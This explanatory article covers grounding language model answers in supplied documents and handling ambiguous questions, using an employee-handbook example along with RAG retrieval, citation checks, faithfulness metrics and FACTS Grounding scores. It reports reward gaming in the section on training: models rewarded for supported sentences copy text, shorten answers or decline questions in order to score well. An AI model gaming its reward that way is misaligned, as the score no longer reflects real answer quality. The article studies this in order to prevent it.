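# Grounding language model answers in supplied documents and handling underspecified questions

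## What do "grounded" and "underspecified" mean?

Grounding a language model's answers means tying them to documents supplied with the question. A law firm may give an assistant a case file, a search company may give it the pages a query returned, and an employer may give it the staff handbook, each with an instruction to answer only from that material. An answer is *grounded* if the supplied documents support every factual claim in it, whether or not the documents are true. A question is *underspecified* if it leaves out information on which the right answer depends. Researchers have mostly studied grounding and underspecification separately, but a good reply from an assistant limited to supplied documents has to fit both the documents and what the user wanted to know.

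Suppose an employer's assistant answers questions from a staff handbook that lists 25 days of annual leave and 16 weeks of parental leave but doesn't mention sabbaticals. An employee asks, "How much leave do I get?" The reply "You get 25 days" is grounded in the handbook. But if the employee is expecting a child and meant parental leave, it answers a different question, and the employee may never notice.

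### How documents and learned knowledge mix

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, selects one and adds it to the text. The probabilities depend on the model's context and its parameters. The *context* is all the text the model has when it answers, including the documents, the question and the operator's standing instructions (the *system prompt*). The parameters are numbers set during training. Whatever the model can state from them without any document is its *parametric knowledge*, and answering from that knowledge alone is *closed-book* answering.

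The usual way of supplying documents got its name from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever searches a collection for passages relevant to the question, and a generator writes the answer with those passages in its context. Their collection was Wikipedia, cut into 21 million chunks of about 100 words, and they simply joined the question and a passage end to end before handing them to the generator. The probability of the next token is then

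$$p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

where *x* is the question, *z* the passage, *y*₁ to *y*ᵢ₋₁ the answer so far and θ the parameters. Passage and parameters go into a single number. Nothing in the output records how much of it came from either.

Lewis and colleagues observed their system combining retrieved passages with what the model had learned in training. One version, which could draw on a different passage for each token, wrote a quiz clue that named two Hemingway novels. The passage mentioning *The Sun Also Rises* dominated while the system produced "Sun", but not for the rest of the title. A generator given the opening "The Sun" and no passages also completed the title. On Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Lewis and colleagues counted this as an advantage,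 which it is for general trivia, but it is a problem for an employer who wants answers only from the handbook.

Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) give a more everyday example in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o four short sentences about the Boeing 717 (it is a jet airliner, it has two engines, it is a twinjet, it has two columns of seats) and asked it to describe the aircraft "with this information". The reply restated the four facts, then added in the same tone that the aircraft holds up to 117 passengers. Across nine models and 200 topics, about a third of the sentences in the answers did not follow from the context, even when the context ran to 50 sentences. This figure applies to 2024 models given a prompt that did not forbid outside knowledge.

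### Grounded and true

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed the most influential test of whether a document "supports" a claim, called "attributable to identified sources". A claim *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The reader first rewrites the claim so that it can be understood without its context. For example, "He was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out". A paragraph with Harrison's birth date (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports this claim, although the number 25 does not appear in it.

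Support therefore includes what a reader can work out, so it isn't always clear whether a statement is supported. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of the total running time of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, 558 minutes, which follows from the running times of three films only if the reader already knows that those films make up the trilogy. Similarly, the handbook supports "You get five weeks of annual leave" only for someone who works five days a week.

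The test leaves truth out on purpose. Rashkin and colleagues avoid judging whether a statement is factual and treat the quality of the source as a separate matter. To see what this does, suppose the employer raised parental leave to 18 weeks last month and nobody updated the handbook. Suppose also that the employer does allow unpaid sabbaticals after five years, under a policy filed somewhere else. All four combinations are then possible:

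| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| The handbook supports it | "You get 25 days of annual leave." | "You get 16 weeks of parental leave." |
| The handbook does not support it | "You can take an unpaid sabbatical after five years." | "You get 30 days of annual leave." |

An assistant that keeps strictly to the handbook will produce the sentence about 16 weeks. Its answer is grounded, even though whoever maintains the handbook made a mistake.

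People use the word "hallucination" for both kinds of failure in this table. It originally meant text without a basis in the input, but according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), it came to cover unfactual output in general as models grew more capable. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where the two senses differ. If a passage contains the claim that water has a smell, then "water is odorless" is a hallucination in the original sense, even though it is true. The original sense is more useful for an assistant tied to documents, so here a *hallucination* is content the supplied documents do not support, and a *factual error* is a false statement about the world. The sabbatical sentence in the table is a hallucination but not a factual error, and the 16-week sentence is a factual error but not a hallucination.

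Researchers disagree about whether a true but unsupported statement is a fault. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, accepted such statements in a summary if they improved it. A good sports report, for example, draws on knowledge of the game. But when they tested systems that wrote one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, their annotators found that over 90% of the material the systems had added was wrong. Those systems are long obsolete, so the percentage does not apply to current models.

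In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) counted a fact missing from the documents as a hallucination even if it might be true, reasoning that models often get detailed facts wrong and that what a model has learned goes out of date. Their corpus holds nearly 18,000 model answers in which human annotators marked every unsupported stretch of text. Possibly true cases have a separate tag so that others can count them differently. Bao and colleagues instead labeled additions that a reader would accept or welcome as "benign".

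The strict standard seems much better suited to a handbook than to a news summary. One employer's leave policy is unlikely to be in any training data, so if a model added a correct detail that wasn't in the handbook, it would be close to luck, and the employee couldn't tell it from an incorrect one.

### Contradicting a document and adding to it

"You get 30 days of annual leave" contradicts the handbook, while "You can take an unpaid sabbatical after five years" adds to it. Either kind of answer can be true or false. For example, under the supposition above, "You get 18 weeks of parental leave" contradicts the handbook but is correct.

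Maynez and colleagues introduced a closely related pair of terms, *intrinsic* hallucination for text that misuses material from the document and *extrinsic* hallucination for text that adds something new. Niu and colleagues use "conflict" and "baseless information" for a similar distinction. The definitions differ slightly between papers. Maynez and colleagues classed "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" as intrinsic because it combined a name and an office that both appeared in the article, though the article neither confirmed nor contradicted it. Bao and colleagues reserve "intrinsic" for content that the passage contradicts. Counts from different papers are therefore not exactly comparable.

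A contradiction can be hard to see when every number in the answer comes from the source. In one example from Niu and colleagues, according to the source passages, 3D ultrasounds are done at 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model's answer recommended 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures". *EvidentialRAG* (2026) notes more generally that a generator with the relevant evidence in its context may still ignore it, distort it or overgeneralize from it.

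Additions are more common than contradictions. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) counts the hallucinated characters in RAGTruth data by type. Added text outweighs contradictory text by about twelve to one in question answering and about two to one in summaries. The paper's detection method found 76% of the plainly added material but only 16% of the plain contradictions. The paper suggests that added text may stand out because it resembles nothing in the input, while a contradiction reuses the document's own words. For a person checking by hand, however, additions are harder to catch. An employee can look up the annual leave figure and spot a wrong number, but no page of the handbook will settle a claim about sabbaticals.

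### Why a question may have no straightforward answer

A question may be clear even when the documents don't contain the answer. For example, "Can I take a sabbatical?" is clear, but the handbook supports neither a yes nor a no. The reply "The company does not offer sabbaticals" would also be an invention. This error is *premise denial*, which means claiming that the thing asked about doesn't exist without knowing whether it does.

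The standard early test of this situation is SQuAD 2.0, introduced in *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018). Paid crowdworkers wrote 53,775 questions that seemed answerable from a given paragraph but were not. One question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, but "Bald Eagle Protection Act" appears nearby as a plausible wrong answer. The best system of the time scored 66.3 on F1, which measures overlap with the reference answer and here also gives credit for correctly declining to answer. Humans scored 89.5, and a program that always declined to answer would have scored 48.9. Roughly half of the wrong answers to the unanswerable questions, from both humans and systems, were exactly the decoys the crowdworkers intended.

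The documents may be wrong, and the error may not be apparent from the context. If a handbook gives an incorrect figure for parental leave, the figure is still the right type of answer, and a reply that repeats it is still grounded. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines "sufficient context" in a way that deliberately allows the context to contain an incorrect answer. The error is detectable only if another document or the model's parametric knowledge contradicts it.

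An *ambiguous question* is an underspecified question with two or more distinct readings that have different answers, such as "How much leave do I get?" *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) found that over half of the Google queries it sampled were ambiguous, many in ways that aren't apparent from the wording. For example, "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" could refer to its cinema release on 16 November 2001 or its London premiere on 4 November. A reader would notice the ambiguity only after reading an article about the film. Min and colleagues conclude that ambiguity depends on both the question and the evidence. Likewise, the employee's question would have had one answer in the handbook if the handbook had listed only annual leave.

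*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether a question is underspecified also depends on the model. "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has one right answer for the 1967 film (Sterling Holloway) and another for the 2016 film (Scarlett Johansson), but a model that has learned about only one of the films has no alternative to offer. The handbook assistant does have an alternative to offer, since both kinds of leave are in its context.

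A question can be underspecified without being ambiguous in this sense. For example, "How much annual leave do I get this year?" has only one meaning, but if the annual allowance is smaller for people who join partway through the year, the answer depends on the asker's start date.

Early work often grouped these cases together. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) criticized SQuAD 2.0 for treating all unanswerable questions as one kind, and reports how legal experts classified 573 unanswerable questions. Of those relevant to privacy policies, 32% were vague or ambiguous. Of those that were both relevant and well-formed, 95.7% asked for something a privacy policy could reasonably be expected to contain but the policy in question did not. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) and *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) make similar distinctions,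 and both separate out questions that rest on a false premise, such as "How long is the sabbatical that everyone gets?" when not everyone gets one. The distinctions matter because the problems need different fixes. Someone in the personnel office has to supply a missing sabbatical policy or correct an outdated figure, whereas the employee can clarify "leave" by adding one word.

### Four ways to respond

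An assistant that receives such a question can do one of four things:

- answer: "You get 25 days."
- abstain, which means saying that the available information does not allow an answer: "The handbook does not cover sabbaticals."
- ask a *clarifying question*: "Do you mean annual leave or parental leave?"
- answer under a stated assumption: "Assuming you mean annual leave, you get 25 days."

The plain answer to an ambiguous question also rests on an assumption but doesn't state it. The meaning that the model assigns to the question without asking is the *inferred intent*. A reply can also answer every reading, as in "25 days of annual leave and 16 weeks of parental leave". This adds little length with two kinds of leave but much more with twenty.

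The right response depends on what is wrong. Abstaining on the leave question would be *over-abstention*, because the handbook contains the answer to either reading. Asking the employee to clarify the sabbatical question would not help, because the employee does not have the missing policy. In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask "as appropriate". Under a fuller OpenAI rule, reproduced in *SpecEval* (2025), the assistant can ask, state an assumption or guess the most likely reading, depending on how serious the consequences of a wrong assumption would be.

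Studies classify responses differently, which affects comparisons of their results. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) sort responses into direct answers, refusals and clarifying questions, and a response can fall into more than one category. *It Depends* (2025) has a separate category for hedged responses such as "if you meant X".

The early benchmarks each rewarded only some of the possible responses. SQuAD 2.0 let a system answer or abstain. AmbigQA asked for a list of all the readings with an answer to each. Min and colleagues said they chose this format to avoid prolonging the user's search with clarifying questions. Tang and colleagues and Su and Cardie were still using AmbigQA's questions in 2026. Rashkin and colleagues' test applies to the claims in a reply, so "You get 25 days of annual leave" passes it whatever the employee meant.

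That gap also appears in much larger systems. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred details in the queries they gave to three deep research agents, programs that search over many steps and write long reports. The answers met the original information need substantially less well, but in the two agents whose citations they could check, the share of cited documents that supported the attached claims did not fall significantly.

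## How is a model held to the documents it is given?

The cheapest way to hold a model to a handbook is to tell it to use nothing else. Nunepalli (2026), in *SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran one question-answering system with two prompts, called "guarded" and "auto". Both gave the model some retrieved passages and the question. They differed in the instructions:

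| | Guarded | Auto |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Use ONLY the information in CONTEXT to answer the QUESTION." | "Answer the QUESTION using the CONTEXT below." |
| If the answer is missing | Reply "I don't know." | No instruction |
| Form of the answer | One short sentence | No instruction |

Under the guarded prompt with five passages, GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, got 30% of 200 SQuAD 2.0 questions right and refused 28.5%. The accuracy is hard to interpret because the prompt asked for a sentence, but an answer had to match the reference wording exactly. Nunepalli gives no separate figures for the auto prompt and ranks the settings by a combined score. The score adds credit for correct answers and justified refusals, and deducts for hallucinations and text processed. The guarded prompt with two passages beat every other fixed setting, including the auto prompt with five. Some of that lead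 comes from processing less text, so the result favors the guarded prompt but doesn't isolate its effect.

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison, though of an artificial case in which six models received questions with a note saying that no facts were available. Under a permissive prompt, the models answered from parametric knowledge and had an F1 score of 0.299, compared with 0.035 under a strict prompt. Even older models can mostly follow an instruction to abstain. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a 50-question test in which GPT-4o, when told to abstain without evidence, never answered when it should have abstained. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so at a rate of 6%.

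An empty context is the easy case, since it contains nothing a model could mistake for an answer. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026) describes building simulated specialist models whose knowledge was supposed to be limited to their own documents. The builders told the models to rely solely on retrieved text. Because models often add what they learned in training anyway, the builders also removed questions that the underlying model could already answer, which an employer can't do with its employees' questions.

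Instructing a model to rely on the supplied documents doesn't guarantee that it will, because the instruction is only more text in the context. It shifts the probabilities of the next tokens, but these also depend on the model's parameters. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may "revert to its training data" when the context contradicts real-world facts, and that in complex requests it may ignore a prohibition that appears too early. The guide therefore advises putting restrictions at the end of the prompt.

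According to the same Google Cloud guide, a blanket "do not infer" can stop the model from doing basic arithmetic or combining facts from different parts of a document. The guide recommends telling the model to reason from the supplied text and use no outside information, but its example of a strictly grounded prompt also forbids inference from the supplied facts. An assistant that followed that example literally could report 25 days of annual leave but couldn't say that this is five working weeks.

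### The leave question in a RAG pipeline

When a model is told to "use only the context", its answer depends on what the context contains. A short handbook may fit in full. For a larger collection, a RAG pipeline selects the passages, and it can fail before the model starts writing. The employee's question "How much leave do I get?" illustrates where this can happen.

The pipeline first splits the handbook into passages called chunks. By default, the service described in OpenAI's *Retrieval* makes chunks of 800 tokens, each sharing 400 tokens with the next. Any stretch of up to 400 tokens therefore appears whole in at least one chunk. A longer section can still be split between chunks, and *Evolve* (2026) lists this mismatch between chunk boundaries and units of meaning among the persistent problems of RAG. Suppose the parental leave section limits the benefit to people with a year's service,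 then gives the 16-week figure two pages later. A chunk can then contain the figure without the condition, and an answer grounded in that chunk would be wrong for a new employee.

The pipeline may rewrite the question as a search query. In one of OpenAI's examples, "How do I file a complaint about a service issue?" becomes "service complaint filing process", which loses nothing important. But a rewriter that turned the leave question into "annual leave allowance" would resolve the ambiguity before the search began.

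Many pipelines then run two searches. Keyword search finds passages that share words with the query, usually giving rare words more weight. Embedding search uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. OpenAI illustrates the difference with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing shares no words with the question and scores 0% on keywords but 65% on embeddings, while a sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% on keywords and 28% on embeddings. Keyword search thus misses relevant passages that use other words, and embedding search can return passages on the right topic that don't contain the answer.

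The two kinds of score are not on the same scale, so pipelines commonly merge the rankings instead, using *reciprocal rank fusion*. Cloudflare's *Hybrid search*, the documentation of a hosted search service, makes this the default. Each passage *d* gets the score

$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_i \frac{1}{k + r_i(d)}$$

where *r*ᵢ(*d*) is its position in ranking *i* and *k* is a constant, usually 60, that keeps a single first place from dominating. A passage that one search didn't find gets nothing from that search. Suppose the parental section reads "New parents can take 16 weeks off" and never uses the word "leave":

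| Passage | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Annual leave is 25 days." | 2 | 1 | 1/62 + 1/61 = 0.0325 |
| "Leave your badge at the desk when you leave." | 1 | 4 | 1/61 + 1/64 = 0.0320 |
| "Give a month's notice if you leave the company." | 3 | 3 | 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.0317 |
| "New parents can take 16 weeks off." | not found | 2 | 1/62 = 0.0161 |

Embedding search ranked the parental passage second, but merging moves it to last, behind the badge passage. If the pipeline keeps three passages, the model doesn't see the other meaning of "leave" and has no reason to ask about it. OpenAI lets developers weight the two searches differently. In this example, embedding search would need about 33 times the weight of keyword search to bring the parental passage into the top three. Cloudflare also offers a method that uses the higher of a passage's two normalized scores, which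 would penalize a passage less for being found by only one search.

A *reranker* may then reorder the results. It takes the question and one passage together as input, whereas embedding search compares lists of numbers computed separately for each. The reranker would probably move the badge down, but it can't restore a passage that an earlier step discarded. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, describe the same asymmetry in Munin, an assistant they built for searching a research group's own papers. If its filter keeps an irrelevant paper, that leads to one unnecessary read. If it discards a relevant one, nobody notices, because the user sees the same result as if the collection had never contained the paper. They therefore tuned the filter to keep too many papers rather than too few.

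Finally, the pipeline joins the instructions, the remaining passages and the question into one prompt. The tool described in OpenAI's *File search* includes up to 20 chunks by default. Including more passages makes the prompt more likely to contain the answer, but doesn't guarantee a better reply. One of Nunepalli's learned policies, which favored ten passages or the auto prompt, retrieved the answer for 79% of the answerable questions, compared with 76% for the fixed guarded setting with five passages, but it didn't answer correctly any more often. Google Cloud warns that a model sometimes stops at the first relevant match, so an assistant might report annual leave and ignore a passage on parental leave further down.

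### Quotes, citations and a second check

The model can still contradict the passages it receives or add to them, so stronger designs require it to show its evidence. *Reduce hallucinations*, Anthropic's guide for developers using its Claude models, recommends that for documents longer than 20,000 tokens, the model first extract word-for-word quotes and then work from those. In another version, the model drafts its answer, looks for a quote to support each claim and removes any claim without one.

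In Munin, the component that reads a paper must return the exact sentence that supports its answer or report that it found nothing. This rule is easier to enforce than a general instruction to stay grounded, because an ordinary program can check whether a quoted sentence occurs in a document. The program can't check whether the model understood the sentence, though, and Fischer and colleagues found that in about 9% of the positive answers, the model had quoted a real sentence and misread it.

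A correct quote may also come from the wrong document. The worst case Fischer and colleagues describe is an invented paper identifier that happens to belong to a real paper. The system then reads that paper and quotes it accurately, without triggering an alarm. An assistant quoting last year's handbook would fail in much the same way.

Code can rule out some errors. When Munin extracts a table, its main model receives only a reference to the data and five sample rows, so it can't miscopy values it never sees. Fischer and colleagues twice tried to stop the model from making too many tool calls by prompting it. Both attempts failed, and a program now stops it at 30 calls per answer.

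Citations can similarly be built into the product. With the feature described in Anthropic's *Citations*, software splits each document into sentences, and the reply comes back in blocks that can list supporting passages and their positions. The model writes only a short pointer to each passage, and the software fills in the cited text. Anthropic says that these citations can't point to a document or location that the developer didn't supply, and that in its tests they had higher recall and precision than citations obtained by prompting. The developer still has to check that each claim has a citation, because some prompts, such as one that demands only structured data, may produce few or none.

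A valid pointer shows that a passage exists, but not that it supports the claim. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tries to assess that support using the model's *attention weights*, which determine how strongly each earlier token feeds into the computation of the next one. The method averages these weights while a model summarizes medical dialogues or radiology reports, links each summary sentence to the source sentences that received the most attention, and treats thinly spread attention as a warning sign. With a medically trained model, withholding the lowest-scoring 20% of the output raised the share of faithful sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%. This would help a clinician decide what to review first, but more than a quarter of the remaining sentences were still unfaithful. With a general-purpose model, the method distinguished faithful from unfaithful sentences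 only slightly better than chance (0.59 on a scale where chance is 0.5, against 0.77 for the medical model).

A separate model can instead check the finished answer before the user sees it. The service described in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* treats each sentence as a claim and compares it with the supplied texts. It returns citations and a support score from 0 to 1 in under half a second, fast enough for a chatbot to check every reply. A sentence passes only if the texts fully support it. In Google Cloud's example, the texts say Kate Winslet and Leonardo DiCaprio starred in *Titanic*. The sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" gets no citations because the texts support only the part about Winslet.

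After a failed check, the system has to decide what to do. Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, proposes a rule for systems that investigate computer outages. A judge model sorts the claims into grounded, ungrounded, contradicted and "complementary", meaning claims that add a compatible point of view. The score is then

$$S = \frac{G + K}{G + U + \rho X + K}$$

where *G*, *U*, *X* and *K* are the total weights of the grounded, ungrounded, contradicted and complementary claims, and ρ sets how much contradictions count. At 0.80 or above the system releases the answer. Between 0.65 and 0.80 it rewrites the answer from the same evidence, and below that it gathers more evidence. Take a reply about leave with three grounded claims and one contradicted claim, all of equal weight. If ρ is 1, the score is 0.75 and the system rewrites the reply. If ρ is 0, the contradiction disappears from the calculation and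 the reply goes out with a perfect score.

The choice between rewriting and searching again suits the pipeline's errors because rewriting can fix a misreported number, but recovering a missing passage takes a new search. Kamelhar limits the number of attempts because searching again can't help if the handbook has no sabbatical policy.

These checks compare the answer with the passages the pipeline selected (the next section covers how accurately judge models do this). If merging dropped the parental passage, the answer "You get 25 days of annual leave" would still have a correct quote and a valid citation, and the selected passages would fully support it.

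### Training against copying

None of these methods changes the model's parameters, including context-aware decoding, which adjusts the token probabilities as the model generates text. Training does change the parameters, so that staying with the documents depends less on the prompt, but the hard part is choosing what to reward.

An obvious choice is the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show why this goes wrong. In their set-up, a model writes eight answers to each question, a checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. But a sentence copied from the passages is nearly always supported. The reward *R* works out as

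$$R = s_{\text{own}} + c\,(s_{\text{copied}} - s_{\text{own}})$$

where *c* is the share of sentences that are copied, and the two *s* terms are the support rates of copied sentences and of sentences in the model's own words. According to human labels on the RAGTruth answers, 1.9% of copied sentences were unsupported, against 12.2% of the others. With those rates, a model that writes everything itself earns 0.878, and one that copies everything earns 0.981 without having become any better at stating what a document means.

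Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on this reward. They tested it on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose reference answers cover several readings:

| Training | Sentences supported | Text copied | Words per answer | Questions declined | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward for supported sentences | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
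| Same, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Same, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

With the plain reward, answers were almost perfectly supported but one-fifth as long. Exact match, which checks the reply for the expected short answers, fell by 18 points, presumably because a 14-word answer seldom has room for more than one reading of the question. When the penalties removed the reward for copying, the model instead declined most questions or wrote *vacuous* sentences, which need no evidence beyond the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

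Their alternative, authored-sentence credit, gives a sentence nothing if it is copied, vacuous or unsupported. A sentence counts as copied if at least half of its words lie in verbatim runs of five or more words. Suppose the handbook says "Employees receive 25 days of annual leave per calendar year." Repeating that line earns nothing, and neither does "You get some leave." But "You get 25 days off a year" earns credit according to the checker's estimate *p* of the probability that the passages support it:

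$$\phi(p) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)$$

The credit is 0 at *p* = 0.5, about 0.58 at *p* = 0.75 and 1 when the checker gives *p* = 1, so the model gets more credit for clearly supported sentences than for barely supported ones.

The usual training algorithm, GRPO, rates each answer against the other answers to the same question and applies that rating to every sentence in it. A copied sentence in a good answer therefore becomes more likely along with the rest. Of the sentences whose probability GRPO changed, it raised 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the supported ones in the model's own words, so it barely distinguished between them. Authored-sentence credit instead compares each sentence with all the sentences in all eight answers, so copied sentences rank at the bottom even when they appear in good answers.

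Pham and colleagues tested four models with up to 9 billion parameters on five question collections, three of which they had kept out of training. Among sentences in the model's own words, the share that was unsupported fell by a median of 38% after training, and the number of supported ones per answer rose by a median of 46%. These figures come from automatic checkers not used in training, and human annotators confirmed the direction. On 250 open-ended questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, the annotators still found 24.8% of sentences unsupported after training, down from 33.2%.

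Because declining a question earns no credit in this training, the trained models decline less often, even when the passages don't contain the answer. Across the five collections, Qwen3.5-9B declined 4.9% of questions before training and 0.2% after. Where the passages lacked the answer, the judge model preferred the untrained model's refusal. An employer that used only this method to answer questions from its handbook could get better-worded answers on topics the handbook covers, such as annual leave, but more invented answers on topics it omits, such as sabbaticals. Pham and colleagues suggest combining the method with training to abstain.

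Copying the handbook's wording may be the best reply to a question about the exact terms of a contract, and Pham and colleagues note that the plain reward already suits applications that prefer verbatim quotation. Their objection matters more for questions that require combining or explaining passages, where a copied line is supported by the document but doesn't fully answer the question.

### Documents only, or documents and general knowledge

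All of this assumes that the operator wants the documents to be the only source, which isn't necessarily a product's default. OpenAI describes file search as a way to "augment the models' inherent knowledge", and the model decides when to search. If an employer connects a handbook this way and adds no restriction, the assistant mixes the handbook's content with the model's own knowledge.

The main argument for restricting a model to the supplied documents is control. If parental leave changes from 16 to 18 weeks, the personnel office can correct the assistant by editing a page. General knowledge also can't replace a private handbook. If the model mixes the two, nobody can be sure where an answer came from, and *Evolve* argues that this makes it impossible to audit or update the knowledge base independently of the model.

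The argument against holding a model strictly to its documents is that every retrieval failure becomes a missing answer. Fischer and colleagues put 199 questions about biology papers to Qwen3.8-27B, first with no documents and then with the five top-ranked results, which were abstracts, in the prompt. Accuracy fell from 38.7% to 21.1%. Abstentions rose from 4.0% to 49.8% because the model declined to answer when the abstracts did not contain the value asked for. Two other models also did worse with the abstracts, although one did so mostly because it stopped without giving a final answer.

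Accuracy alone makes this result look worse than it was, because the documents roughly halved the wrong answers as well as the right ones. Qwen3.8-27B answered about 57% of the questions wrongly with no documents and about 29% with the abstracts. That is a bad result for a trivia game, but it may be a good one for questions about parental leave, because an employee who gets no answer can ask the personnel office, while one who gets a wrong answer may make plans based on it.

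Much of the loss also came from poor retrieval rather than from relying on documents. When the same model could search repeatedly and read full papers, still with no internet access, its accuracy rose to 66.3%. An operator whose strict assistant refuses too often should probably check the search quality before letting the model answer from memory.

Still, a complete ban on outside knowledge goes too far for some questions. If the handbook says that part-time staff get leave "pro rata" but doesn't define the term, a strict assistant would have to refuse to explain this ordinary expression to an employee who asks. A sensible compromise is to require a document for any claim about the employer's rules, but allow explanations from general knowledge if they are labelled as such. Kamelhar's score allows for this because it weights each claim by its type of evidence. An operator can set the weight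 of general knowledge close to zero where the rules are strict and higher elsewhere.

The marking works best if software does it. A model told to label its own general knowledge may fail to do so, just as it may fail to stay within the context. If the interface instead labels every uncited sentence "not from the handbook", an employee can at least see which parts of a reply have no cited source.

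## How is unsupported content measured, and how much is there?

To block bad replies or rank models, a developer needs a score for how well the documents support each reply. There are several ways to compute this score, and they can give completely different results for the same reply.

Suppose the assistant has only two sentences of the handbook in its context: "Employees receive 25 days of annual leave per calendar year. New parents can take 16 weeks of parental leave." An employee asks about leave. Here are three possible replies:

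- Correct: "You get 25 days of annual leave and 16 weeks of parental leave."
- Swapped: "You get 16 days of annual leave and 25 weeks of parental leave."
- Padded: the correct reply, followed by "You can take an unpaid sabbatical after five years."

| Measure | Correct | Swapped | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the reply's words that occur in the handbook text | 77% | 77% | 55% |
| Trained classifier (0 to 1), if it works as intended | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | below 0.5 |
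| Share of claims that the handbook text supports | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Verdict on the whole reply | pass | fail | fail |

*Word overlap* takes the least computation of any measure and needs no model. It gives the correct reply and the swapped one the same score because both contain the same words. It also gives reworded answers lower scores. For example, "Your yearly holiday entitlement is five weeks" shares only one of its seven words with the handbook text, although the text supports it for a five-day week.

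A *trained classifier* is a model built for this one task. The best known is HHEM, from Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software. HHEM takes a source text and a text based on it, and returns a number between 0 and 1. Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. The classifier is fast enough to score thousands of texts, but nobody could tell from a score of 0.3 for the padded reply that the sabbatical sentence was the problem.

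*Claim splitting* does locate the problem. A language model breaks the reply into separate statements, then checks each one against the documents. RAGAS, a popular toolkit for testing RAG systems, calls the result faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|}$$

where *S* is the set of statements in the reply and *V* the subset that the documents support. The padded reply makes three statements, two of them supported, so *F* is 0.67. The result depends on how the model does the splitting, though. If it divided the last sentence into three (sabbaticals exist, they are unpaid, they require five years' service), *F* would drop to 0.4 without a word of the reply having changed.

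Finally, a judge model can give one *verdict on the whole reply*, failing it if any claim lacks support. This suits an employer who would be embarrassed by a single invented benefit, but it gives a reply with one unsupported claim the same score as a reply that is entirely invented.

None of these measures checks whether a reply answers what the employee meant to ask. However, the FACTS Grounding benchmark includes a check meant to catch answers that don't address the request.

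### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding to test whether answers are accurate to a supplied text and detailed enough to be useful. According to LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects model scores, the benchmark has 1,719 examples. Each contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and a system prompt telling the model to use only that document.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version. People wrote the prompts, which cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law, and involve answering questions, summarizing documents or rewriting them. One prompt pairs a text on federal prosecutions over medical marijuana with the question "What did the first circuit conclude?" The writers were told to avoid requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics or creative writing, so the benchmark should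 be easier than much of what users ask.

Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, then grade each answer separately. An answer passes only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. The score is the percentage of answers that pass, averaged over the two judges.

On its own, this rule would let an answer score well while saying almost nothing. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The report supports that sentence, but it doesn't help the user. The same two judges therefore also check whether each answer sufficiently addresses the request, and an answer that doesn't counts as inaccurate, however well supported. If an employee asked "How much leave do I get?", the judges would presumably disqualify "The handbook provides for several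 kinds of leave" but probably not "You get 25 days", which looks like a proper answer.

In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues published these scores, among others:

| Model | FACTS Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
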